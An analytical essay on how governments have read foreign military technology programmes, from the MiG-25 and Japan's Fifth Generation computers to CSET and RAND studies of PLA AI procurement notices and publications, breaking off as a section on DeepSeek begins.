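The error about the MiG-25 was much easier to correct. It took one aircraft and a few weeks' work, because engineers could examine the machine directly. They could put a magnet to the skin or open up the radar, and no rival agency could then dispute that the metal was steel rather than titanium.

The United States needed nearly four years, a secret satellite programme and a spy whom the Soviet authorities later executed to correct its missile forecasts. This produced an accurate count and a forecast that held for about two years, the time it took to build a launch complex. Beyond that, the number of missiles depended on decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made and could change, partly in response to American purchases. Analysts therefore had to keep correcting the forecast, and within a few years they were wrong in the other direction. The armed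 services also had a reason to keep disputing the forecast, because their budgets depended on it.

The comparison depended partly on luck. American analysts misread the MiG-25 for nine years before Belenko defected in one, which no agency could have planned. Evidence from a captured aircraft also goes out of date. The Soviet Union knew exactly what Belenko had given away, and within a few years it was fitting its MiG-25s with a better radar.

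Neither correction saved much money. The F-15 was already in squadron service when Belenko landed, so the discovery came too late to simplify its design. The loss was modest, because a fighter designed to beat an overestimated MiG-25 could also beat the real aircraft it was likely to meet. The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the corrected missile estimate came in September 1961, before any of them were on alert.

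## Japan's Fifth Generation computers and the American response, 1981 to 1993

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that it would develop computers for the 1990s that could reason, translate and hold a conversation. The Fifth Generation project was civilian, and Japan was an American ally. MITI presented its plans at an international conference and invited Britain to take part. Even so, the project helped persuade the US Congress to pay for a military AI programme that eventually cost $1 billion. This is the earliest large case of a government changing its AI research because of where it judged a foreign programme was heading.

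### Reasoning machines by the 1990s

MITI counted four earlier generations of computer, from vacuum tubes to densely packed chips, and wanted the fifth to work on a different principle, logic programming. An ordinary program lists instructions that a computer carries out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules (Kenji is Aiko's father; a father's father is a grandfather), and the computer works out what follows. Each step is called an inference. A hard question may need millions of inferences, but a machine can often make many at once, so the Japanese engineers planned to share the work among hundreds of processors. They chose a logic language called Prolog, whereas American AI researchers mostly used Lisp, according to a history of the project from San José State University.

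By January 1983, American officials had a list of Japan's ten-year targets, in charts attached to *Supercomputers* (1983), an Intelligence Community Staff memo to three intelligence agencies. The Japanese aimed for 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second, when existing logic machines performed about 10,000. They wanted a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would do 90 per cent of the work itself, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translators. They also wanted programs that could use 10,000 or more rules to diagnose illnesses or advise engineers, and could take questions in ordinary speech.

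The team was small. Time's *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines* reported that Kazuhiro Fuchi, the engineer in charge, had about three dozen scientists in Tokyo and a government commitment of $450 million. The project later employed around 100 young engineers and received ¥54.15 billion, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). The $450 million was worth about ¥107 billion at 1983 exchange rates, so the project received roughly half the amount that had alarmed foreign readers.

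### Plans, cars and memory chips

Very little of the evidence US officials had in 1983 concerned working machines. The Intelligence Community Staff's charts took the targets from two computer magazines, BYTE and Computerworld. The memo asked the agencies how likely the Japanese were to succeed and what they based that opinion on, and gave them less than two weeks to reply. CIA analysts wrote a technical assessment, but the agency withheld 26 pages when it released the file in 2010. The rest of its reply was calm. The CIA said it generally did not use foreign computers for security reasons, and its covering memo, *Supercomputers*, said the agency was not sure it needed a supercomputer at all. The memo reported no strong support in government for a concentrated response to Japan.

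Scientists and Congress raised the alarm. *Japanese supercomputer technology*, an article in Science from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, judged that the Fifth Generation and a separate Japanese project on fast scientific computers would probably succeed. It warned that American military research might come to depend on foreign machines. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in a 1983 book that Japan was about to take over AI, an American invention. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon agency that had funded his work for years, as one body that could respond.

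In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), the main history of the American programme, reports that Battista pointed to what Japanese companies had done to American carmakers and were now doing to chipmakers. He advised DARPA to spend substantially more than the $50 million it was requesting to start its programme.

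This was trajectory-based reasoning, and some of it was sound. Japanese firms had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. But they had done it by making a familiar product better and more cheaply, whereas nobody had built a large parallel reasoning machine, and it was unclear what such a machine would be good for. The budget, the targets and the long hours in the skyscraper showed how badly MITI wanted one. Observers could still see only plans when Creative Computing (1984) told readers that the Japanese were "planning the miracle product".

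Some experts read the plan as a threat, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, saw it as an attempt to break Japan's habit of copying foreign technology, which he thought many Japanese found embarrassing. He still took Japan seriously, and in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) he described it as having replaced the Soviet Union as the world's second industrial power.

### How DARPA used Japan

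Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought American computer research had been underfunded since the mid-1970s. He suggested a large new programme to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan's MITI was unveiling its own. In his first written proposal, in September 1982, Kahn used Japan to justify the budget. He wrote that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology and aimed to lead the world in computers by the 1990s.

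Kahn and Cooper also went to Japan to see for themselves. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and had taken the wrong technical path, but they still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians, adding that he had done so unabashedly in private talks with members of Congress. He said he had made the trip to gather material for the argument.

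In public, DARPA gave other reasons. A May 1983 draft named the Soviet Union as the rival. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan published that October, opens with the need to hold off larger enemy forces, and its executive summary never mentions Japan. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third.

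Cooper's account needs some caution because Roland and Shiman began their research late in 1992, when the Japanese project had visibly disappointed and an official looking back had every reason to remember doubting it. Other people were sincerely frightened. Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, feared that Japanese companies would take American discoveries to market first, and he wrote to the heads of computer companies to warn them. But if Cooper remembered correctly, the agency asking for the money had a lower opinion of the Japanese programme than the politicians who approved the funding, and saw no advantage in correcting them. In the missile gap, by contrast, Air Force officers at least defended their high figures as true.

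### What Strategic Computing built

DARPA promised "machine intelligence" and chose three military applications to demonstrate it, one for each service. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle at sea. DARPA expected the applications to create demand for better chips, faster computers and more intelligent software, which other researchers would develop at the same time. By the end of 1985 it was paying for 92 projects at 60 institutions.

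The self-driving vehicle got the most publicity. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built an eight-ton machine that followed a road using a video camera. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and mud on the road confused it, and each program for finding the road worked in some conditions and failed in others. In a demonstration in November 1987, it averaged 14 kilometres an hour, 4 more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic rubbish bins. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988. The Army had never shown much interest, and one officer complained that a huge, slow, white vehicle would make an easy target. Carnegie Mellon University continued working on its own self-driving vans and had built five vehicles by 1995.

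DARPA also cancelled the pilot's assistant, though some of its components proved useful. The naval project did best. The Pacific Fleet worked closely with the developers and received two expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) to help with planning and analysis. Speech recognition also went well. By late 1989 a program called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 per cent accuracy, at close to the speed of normal speech.

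The biggest technical success was in parallel computing. Many engineers had doubted that a machine with thousands of processors could work, but DARPA funded several that did, including the Connection Machine from the start-up Thinking Machines. These computers were very hard to program, however, and most AI software could not take advantage of them. DARPA gradually stopped talking about machine intelligence and pursued computing speed for its own sake. Strategic Computing ended quietly on 30 June 1993, after spending just over $1 billion, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy the next year.

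### MCC and Alvey

American companies organised a response of their own. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, called 18 industry leaders to a meeting in Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), which opened in September 1983 with 19 member companies. Rivals paid to join, sent researchers to work together, and shared the resulting patents. Roland and Shiman put the total investment at $300 million over eight years. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the antitrust damages that companies could face for joint research.

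MCC's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to teach a computer common sense by typing in everyday facts. Cyc became a separate company in the mid-1990s without having produced a machine that reasoned like a person. The change in the law may have mattered more, since by 1991 American companies had registered over 173 research consortia.

Britain sent a delegation of officials, academics and business people to Japan for the October 1981 conference. The government then set up the Alvey programme, named after John Alvey, the British Telecom executive who chaired the committee that proposed it. The programme ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which taxpayers paid roughly £200 million and industry the rest. It supported research on chips, software engineering and expert systems, and got universities and companies used to working together. It did not rescue the British computer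 industry, and in 1990 Fujitsu, one of the firms behind the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

### What became of the Fifth Generation

The Japanese engineers built the hardware they had promised. They produced five models of a parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum. Their system reached about 150 million inferences a second, within the range planned ten years earlier. But few people outside the project wanted to program in its language, and ordinary workstations had become so fast and cheap that buyers had little reason to choose a special machine. The project never produced the translator or the conversational adviser in the form MITI had described. Fuchi told The New York Times in June 1992 that critics who had once thought him reckless now complained that he had missed his grand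 goals.

Foreign scientists who reviewed the work judged it more favourably. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the project for showing that engineers could design hardware and software together around logic, and for the speed it gained from parallel processing. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part of the ten-year project was how the Japanese had planned it, by gathering experts and building agreement among them.

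Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics applied the wrong test, because the project's purpose was basic research for the whole world and never Japanese competitiveness. They go too far in ruling out competitiveness, since the Intelligence Community Staff's charts, which draw on material from May 1981, show that one of the hopes for the project was to preserve Japan's ability to compete internationally. Still, MITI published the results, so Americans could have had most of the benefit for free.

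### Wasted money or a useful scare?

Congress, at least, misjudged Japan, but the $1 billion Washington spent was not all wasted. DARPA did not copy the Japanese design, and much of what it bought would have been worth having even without MITI's programme. The planners of both programmes made a deeper mistake in expecting intelligence to come from large collections of hand-written rules running on special hardware. Both programmes ended with fast parallel computers and too little software to run on them. In Strategic Computing, DARPA also discounted neural networks, which learn from examples and are the basis of nearly all AI today. That was probably the programme's most serious error, and it had little to do with Japan, because American AI researchers already preferred rules.

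The opposite reading is that the scare brought money to good research that nobody would otherwise have funded. Speech recognition, parallel computing and a logistics program called DART support this view. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's help in the 1991 Gulf War was worth more than everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They conclude that DARPA probably used the money more effectively than most government research programmes do.

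The second reading is closer to the truth, though it overstates the scare's effect. DARPA would probably have received some new money for computing without the Fifth Generation, but less of it and later. The Reagan administration was already raising defence spending at a record rate, Kahn had his idea before he could have known much about MITI's, and a Pentagon programme on advanced chips dated from 1979. Roland and Shiman name Japan as one of four causes, alongside Reagan's budget, the state of the technology, and the partnership between Kahn and Cooper.

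To win funding, DARPA promised Congress robot vehicles and thinking machines on a timetable, and the promises distorted the work. The day after a successful demonstration in November 1987, a panel visited Martin Marietta's site. One member, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, complained that the engineers were looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration instead of using the new research.

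### Would milestones have helped?

If Congress had insisted in 1983 on evidence about specific Japanese machines, analysts could have reported that the fastest logic machines ran at around 10,000 inferences a second and that Japan needed an improvement of at least 10,000 times. But Kahn promised 100 million inferences a second by 1990 in his own draft plan for DARPA. That was the bottom of the Japanese range, so an American who dismissed the Japanese target as unrealistic would have had to dismiss part of DARPA's plan as well.

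Tracking inferences per second in later years would have been misleading. The Japanese reached their target, so an agency following that figure would have reported steady progress and eventually success. A Japanese analyst watching the American vehicle would have made the same mistake in November 1987, when it beat its speed requirement five months before DARPA cancelled it. Better measures would have been how well a prototype translated a previously unseen page, how many outsiders chose to write programs for the machine, and whether the machine was still faster for the price than an ordinary workstation. The last measure requires watching the whole computer industry, including American companies, which is closer to net assessment than to studying a single foreign system.

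None of this evidence existed when Congress voted. It would have become available around 1986 or 1987, in time to influence later budgets, but by then the budget debate was about the federal deficit, and Strategic Computing was cut because of it, regardless of how Japan was doing.

The only check available in 1983 was expert opinion about the Japanese design. DARPA's two leading officials had already formed an opinion while in Japan, and Congress could have asked them to put it in writing. The Pentagon could also have asked the Defense Science Board, its panel of outside advisers, which was studying military uses of the new computers. Two board members doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed. But the board's instructions did not cover the competition with Japan, and DARPA's programme was already a year old when the board reported in December 1984.

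## Reading the Chinese military's AI procurement notices

Analysts who study AI in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), can look at what the PLA tries to buy, whereas American officials in 1983 had to judge Japan's computer project largely by its published plans. PLA units publish procurement notices that invite companies to bid for work, and thousands of them concern AI. A unit that wants a usable product has to describe it fairly accurately, so a notice is usually less misleading than a speech or a parade.

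In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University examined more than 9,000 such notices from 2023 and 2024. Each notice describes a particular purchase, sometimes down to the angle from which a camera must recognise a face, but the system usually does not exist yet. The notices are therefore weak evidence of what the PLA can do today, but better evidence of where its AI programme is heading, provided that thousands of small requests form a coherent programme.

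### How a language model sorted the notices

The researchers searched a larger collection of PLA procurement documents for hand-picked AI-related keywords, and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to help judge whether each document concerned AI. The model then translated the selected notices into English and extracted the main details of each project. Probasco and colleagues read a large subset themselves, referring to the Chinese text. This manual review catches notices that the model wrongly included, but it misses any that the model wrongly rejected, because nobody reads the rejected ones.

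The researchers defined AI broadly. They included anything that might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection and labelling of data, except for medical systems. Virtual-reality platforms and factory automation therefore count towards the 9,000. The researchers found no request for a major weapon system. They left most notices about robots, vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers. This paper concentrates on how the PLA senses, communicates, decides and aims.

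Some notices were ambiguous even in the original Chinese. The word *mubiao* can mean a target to shoot at or an object that a sensor is looking for, and the notices about space were often too short to show which was meant. An office that asked for an "algorithm" to work out a satellite's orbit may have wanted AI or ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers generally included such cases, so their findings may somewhat overstate the breadth of the PLA's interest in AI.

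Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The notices are no longer online, and the authors withheld references to individual documents because they considered the material sensitive. They invite readers with questions to contact them.

### What the PLA asked for

Many requests were for decision-support software, which helps commanders understand a situation and choose what to do. PLA offices wanted programs to forecast unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. One office wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armies are buying such tools, but the PLA has an extra reason to, because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement.

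For use at sea, the PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, help torpedoes home in on targets, and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted data on the sea, including background noise, saltiness and changes in temperature with depth, all of which affect how sound travels. The makers of Heron, the invented submarine-hunting AI, would have needed nearly everything on that list, but a fisheries scientist could use much of it too. Probasco and colleagues assume a military or security purpose because the buyer is the PLA. They connect the requests to American submarines, which are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan.

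The space notices were similar. They concerned software to track satellites, work out which way they are pointing, detect when they change orbit, and predict what equipment they carry.

One office asked for an "intelligent deepfake system", which would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a searchable library of fakes. Operators could then swap faces in a video or generate a new scene with voices. Another office wanted tools to detect deepfakes, including four detection models and three sets of test data. A third wanted portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which suggests that the PLA has domestic as well as foreign audiences in mind.

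The cyber requests included a defensive platform that would lure intruders onto decoy systems and trace them back to their source. Another request was for a tool to test encryption methods, one of which was probably a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers think the PLA may want to read messages it intercepted years ago.

Much of the rest was mundane. One base wanted to buy over 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. An office wanted to search phones and payment records for signs of gambling, although it is unclear whose phones.

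Most budgets were relatively small, and many deadlines were only three to six months away. The researchers conclude that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply and expects some to fail. It also seems to be looking for suppliers outside the state-owned arms conglomerates, which have struggled with this kind of technology. But many notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the youngest companies.

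### From a request to a ship at sea

Suppose a Chinese naval institute publishes a notice asking for software that recognises submarines from sonar recordings, to be ready in five months. The notice shows that someone at the institute wants the software and expects to have the money. Some of the documents in CSET's collection are weaker evidence, since they only announce an intention to buy.

The institute must then choose a supplier. It may receive no acceptable bids, or lose its budget before signing a contract. If it signs one, it may announce the award, which proves that a named company has promised to do the job. CSET's earlier *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* used procurement records to examine which companies work for the PLA.

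After winning the contract, the company may deliver late, or supply something that meets the terms but is of little use. Outsiders rarely learn the outcome, because neither side has much reason to publish it.

Delivered software may also not work. A program that identifies nine submarines in ten on the supplier's own recordings could do far worse in a strait full of freighters, and the institute might not find out. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) quotes Chinese specialists who complain that the PLA lacks proper standards for testing AI systems, and that nobody can test such systems in every situation a war might produce.

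Finally, sailors have to use the software. It must run on a ship's computers with the ship's own sonar, and the crew must trust it enough to change course based on its output. A prototype can succeed at every earlier stage and still stay in the laboratory.

Probasco and colleagues have evidence only of the PLA's requests. They state that they do not know whether the proposals led to workable products or whether the PLA adopted them. Conversely, troops may already use AI that never appeared in a public notice, because a military university developed it or an arms manufacturer supplied it in secret.

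### What secrecy hides, and why nobody counted

The collection contains no classified documents, so some subjects are probably missing. Secrecy may also distort the overall picture. If large, slow and sensitive projects go through closed channels, the public notices will mostly cover small, quick and experimental ones, however the PLA buys everything else. The deadlines of three to six months are therefore good evidence of how the PLA treats new commercial suppliers, but they don't show that it buys AI quickly in general.

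Even so, some of the public notices describe surprisingly sensitive work, such as orbital warfare and cyber attack. The most likely reason is that a unit that wants help from companies it has never worked with must tell them what it needs.

Some notices might also be deliberately deceptive. The security company Recorded Future (2025) has written about information that could mislead Western intelligence analysts and make open sources less valuable. Faking thousands of notices would be difficult because real companies would bid for the work, but a handful would be easy to plant and might be enough to mislead readers if analysts quoted the most alarming ones.

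The study does not report how many notices concerned submarines or deepfakes, on the grounds that counts by category would mislead. Some notices were too vague to sort, and others involved several techniques or tasks at once. The concern is reasonable, since a unit may announce its intentions and later invite bids, leaving two documents for one purchase, and an order for 1,000 cameras would count the same as one for a small piece of sonar software.

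But the paper also describes a "persistent focus" on maritime awareness and a "preponderance" of requests for deepfake and psychological tools. These are claims about quantity, and without figures a reader can't tell whether there were thirty undersea requests or three thousand. Rough totals, with a warning that the categories overlap, would have been more useful than these descriptions.

### What PLA authors write

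Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), who work with the RAND Corporation, studied the same programme through its publications. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. The academic articles came from 16 Chinese journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

Much of this writing concerns the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. For example, two authors from an air defence brigade proposed that commanders stop assigning targets to particular weapons in advance. Commanders would instead publish a running list of targets, and software would assign each one to the best-placed weapon, as a delivery app assigns orders to drivers.

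The RAND and CSET studies both found strong Chinese military interest in combining data from many kinds of sensor, helping commanders decide faster, and controlling large groups of drones. RAND's evidence also extends beyond requests to actual use, at least in logistics, where the Chinese army, navy and air force have all reported that local units use AI to help run their warehouses. In PLA publications, Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster combat decisions and cooperating drones, with no concrete use.

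In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that a single operator at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA university, could control more than 200 drones. That is well above the 80 aircraft in CSET's notice, but flying in formation for a television report is much easier than operating 200 miles away while an enemy jams the radio.

The choice of journals affects some of RAND's results. Wang and colleagues found far more research on AI for weapons than on AI for logistics, but their 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Communication Countermeasures*, which were unlikely to publish much on logistics. They acknowledge that they could read only the abstracts of some articles and had no good way to judge which articles mattered to the PLA.

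Bresnick, who also co-wrote the procurement study, had earlier examined 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Twenty were by people affiliated with the PLA, and most of the others were by defence engineers and civilian academics. The writers complained that some of the PLA's data was still on paper. They also said that China had little combat data for training its systems, because it had not fought a war for more than four decades, and that exercises were a poor substitute. They criticised Chinese sensors, especially underwater ones, and doubted that military networks could carry enough data in a battle.

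Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, so Bresnick treated recommendations as indirect criticism. If an engineer urged the PLA to develop better underwater sensors, Bresnick took it as a sign that the existing ones were inadequate.

The same reasoning applies to procurement notices, which show both what a military wants and what it lacks. If the PLA requested software to find submarines in 2024, an American admiral can conclude that his submarines will be in more danger in ten years, or that the PLA was dissatisfied with its ability to find them when it made the request. Both conclusions are reasonable, and he needs both to decide how urgently to act.

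Decision support is a harder case. The PLA wants the software partly to make up for weak officers, but several writers in RAND's study argue that officers need much better training to use it well. They have to ask it sensible questions and notice when it is wrong, which is hard for officers who can't assess a situation themselves.

### What the Pentagon and Congress reported

The Pentagon's annual report to Congress on China's military, released in December 2025, discusses AI more cautiously than most headlines about it, judging by the passages in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. In two of them, officials describe what the PLA could do. They write that large language models are "useful for a range of military applications", such as writing code for cyber operations and answering commanders' questions, and that China's policy of linking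 civilian and military research gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put private companies' advances into its own systems.

The report also listed areas in which Beijing kept investing during 2024, including uncrewed systems, intelligence collection, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. The list closely matches CSET's findings. This agreement is some evidence that both are right, since the Pentagon has secret sources that CSET lacks. But the two are not fully independent, because Probasco and colleagues rely on earlier editions of the Pentagon report for their account of Chinese doctrine, and government analysts can also read public procurement notices.

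The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation on 20 November, mainly about American businesses. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, describes its focus on Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere, which use Chinese models that anyone can download and run. The committees also looked at what the PLA was doing with Chinese models, to show why American companies' use of them might be dangerous.

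*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a story by the news agency IANS, describes purchasing records that name particular products. In October 2024 a notice called for models from the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026 the PLA wanted servers for a command system that could run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, two other Chinese models. A notice dated 10 July specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and specified that the model should support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

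People associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had also visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Some of the coverage soon dropped that last point. IANS's headline said that the military had "sought" DeepSeek. The same day, ChinaTechNews ran an AI-rewritten agency story on the same findings, *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). It opened by saying that the military was "actively using" the models, although the notices were only requests.

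### When notices add up to a direction

Many notices are stronger evidence than one only if they are reasonably independent. CSET found that requests for base security systems were strikingly similar. If a hundred bases copied one standard specification, their notices reflect a single decision, and an analyst who counts them separately will overestimate the PLA's enthusiasm.

Judging direction also requires measuring change over time, but Probasco and colleagues treat their two years of notices as a single period. To show that the PLA was turning towards undersea AI, they would need to know what share of its notices concerned the subject in 2019 or 2021, and whether the budgets had grown. They recommend continued monitoring for this purpose, but the original notices have disappeared, which suggests that the PLA could make monitoring difficult.

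In three of the notices in the House report, taken in date order, the PLA sought a language model for an office, then for a command system, and then for practising attacks. According to ChinaTechNews, the committees also reported PLA interest in using AI for medical records, clinical decisions and software development. These uses don't fit a steady move towards cyber attack, and any claim about the PLA's overall direction has to account for them.

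Undersea detection is the best case for a judgement of direction, because different kinds of evidence agree. Engineers complained about underwater sensors in 2020–22. Purchasing offices then asked for ocean data and sonar software, and researchers in RAND's sample were working on clearer underwater images while complaining that they had little data. Because an engineer writing for colleagues and an office spending its budget have different reasons to exaggerate, an intelligence agency could say with fairly high confidence that the PLA is making a serious effort to find submarines with AI. It would have little basis for saying whether or when the effort will succeed.

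Analysts could learn more from later purchases. A unit that orders training courses for operators, or a second, larger batch of the same software, has probably found the first batch useful. Wang and colleagues also suggest watching military exercises and transfers of PLA staff to civilian AI projects where they could gain experience.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Americans should judge Chinese AI systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Analysts can test a downloadable model such as DeepSeek on their own computers, but not sonar software that exists only as a description in a request for bids.

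### From notices to American policy

Probasco and colleagues draw seven lessons for Washington. The best supported is that the United States should invest in counter-sensing, meaning ways to hide from Chinese sensors, deceive them, or keep fighting after being detected. Submarines and satellites take years to build and stay in service for a long time, so the direction of Chinese research matters even if today's products are poor. Research on decoys is also fairly cheap, and it would still be useful against other navies if the Chinese effort failed.

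The notices would be a bad basis for a technical decision such as redesigning a submarine. Some specify performance, such as 97 per cent accuracy in recognising a face from the side, but a supplier may never meet these requirements. An American programme office that needs a critical intelligence parameter, the threshold at which a foreign threat would undermine its weapon, has to estimate how well the Chinese system actually performs.

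The study also argues, much less convincingly, that the PLA's short deadlines should push the Pentagon to reform its own purchasing. Nobody outside China knows how many of the quick projects produced anything useful, and the public notices probably overstate how quickly the PLA buys. The Pentagon may already be ahead in working with start-ups, since it has a special unit for them, while many PLA notices exclude companies less than three years old. The reform also had other causes, and the Pentagon had begun it six months before the study appeared.

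Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for processors designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. They conclude that looser export controls would help the PLA. This conclusion was timely because in December 2025 President Trump had said he would let Nvidia sell a more advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

The requests show that the PLA wants American chips, which is a good reason not to sell it any. It is harder to judge how much export controls can keep from the PLA. A six-month prototype needs few processors, and a military buyer can probably get those through a middleman even when large sales are illegal. Controls do more to slow the companies that train large models, but once one of them releases a model for anyone to download, the PLA can use it. The controls also give Beijing a reason to make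 its own chips. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) says Beijing already wants to control every layer of AI technology, partly to strengthen its military.

Probasco and colleagues also recommend that American officials discuss the responsible use of AI decision support with China, although they don't expect a binding agreement. They also think Washington may have to reconsider how it sends warnings. If PLA software sorts the news and summarises foreign ship movements for commanders, a program may interpret an American signal, perhaps wrongly, before it reaches the Chinese general it was meant for.

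CSET's earlier advice is in some tension with the call for faster purchasing. In *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, CSET examined 58 journal articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics wrote between 2016 and 2020. It recommended that the United States avoid arms racing and weigh the drawbacks of each system before building it. It gave the example of software to track China's mobile missile launchers, which would be valuable to American forces. But China relies on those launchers to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and might respond by building more of them or preparing to fire sooner.

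The same study favoured restricting the PLA's access to chips and data. It did not establish whether China would hold back if the United States did. But Chinese experts often cited the American lead to argue for spending more on military AI, which gave Washington a reason not to exaggerate that lead.

### How Chinese strategists read the Third Offset

The Pentagon also announces what it wants, and Chinese officers read the announcements. In November 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, launched what became known as the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to counter the growing missile forces of China and Russia with new technology, above all AI and robots. The name referred to two earlier attempts to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Chinese strategists had watched American forces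 use the second set to defeat Iraq in 1991 and feared that a third offset would again leave the PLA a generation behind.

At first the strategy consisted mostly of speeches, research projects and budget requests. Pentagon officials had largely stopped using its name within about three years, but the Chinese effort lasted much longer.

In 2015 the PLA began a major reorganisation. It put its science and technology commission directly under the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, and created a Strategic Support Force for space, cyber and electronic warfare. A national plan in 2017 called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment. That October, China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", its term for building warfare around AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi of the Central Military Commission called this a "rare opportunity"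 to overtake competitors.

The Third Offset was only one cause. The reorganisation was also meant to get the army, navy and air force to fight together, which they did badly. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the match impressed Chinese officers and politicians. The 2017 plan was also about economic growth. American strategy probably made the military part of the work more urgent and gave its supporters a rival to cite.

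CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of US spending and forces. It compared their fears to American fears of a missile gap during the Cold War. The experts worried that the United States could overwhelm Chinese air defences, break into command systems, or leave Beijing too little time to respond to an attack. The systems they named included the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI, and software for finding weaknesses in computer networks and for helping commanders make decisions.

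CSET checked these fears against public reporting, so secret American programmes may have justified more of them than it could tell. Secret Chinese programmes may likewise exceed anything in the PLA's notices. Self-interest probably contributed to the fears too, since a Chinese engineer seeking research money has much the same reason to describe a formidable enemy as the American Air Force had in 1960.

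The belief in an American lead lasted into the next decade. Most of the experts Bresnick studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Researchers from a Tsinghua University laboratory wrote that China's was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration. In the same years, American officials and business leaders were warning that China might overtake the United States. Bresnick suggested that talks between the two governments might help prevent an arms race, and proposed subjects such as testing standards and the role of AI in nuclear command.

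The more recent articles in RAND's study show similar suspicions. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology argued that a certain "hegemonic country" would intervene abroad more readily once it had large numbers of autonomous weapons. When Google loosened its limits on military uses of its AI in early 2025, an official PLA social media account warned the United States against opening Pandora's box.

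Chinese analysts have plenty of new material on US military AI. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to millions of its staff. DefenseScoop reported that Google's Gemini came first, that xAI's Grok would follow, and that the platform's first users gave it mixed reviews. Beijing can learn from a Pentagon press release, without reading procurement notices, that the US military has bought these models. It would still have to find out which units use them, for what, and whether those units fight better as a result.

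## DeepSeek and the estimate of China's distance from the frontier

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before answering. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several standard tests, only about six weeks after o1's general release. DeepSeek also claimed to have spent far less than American companies. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

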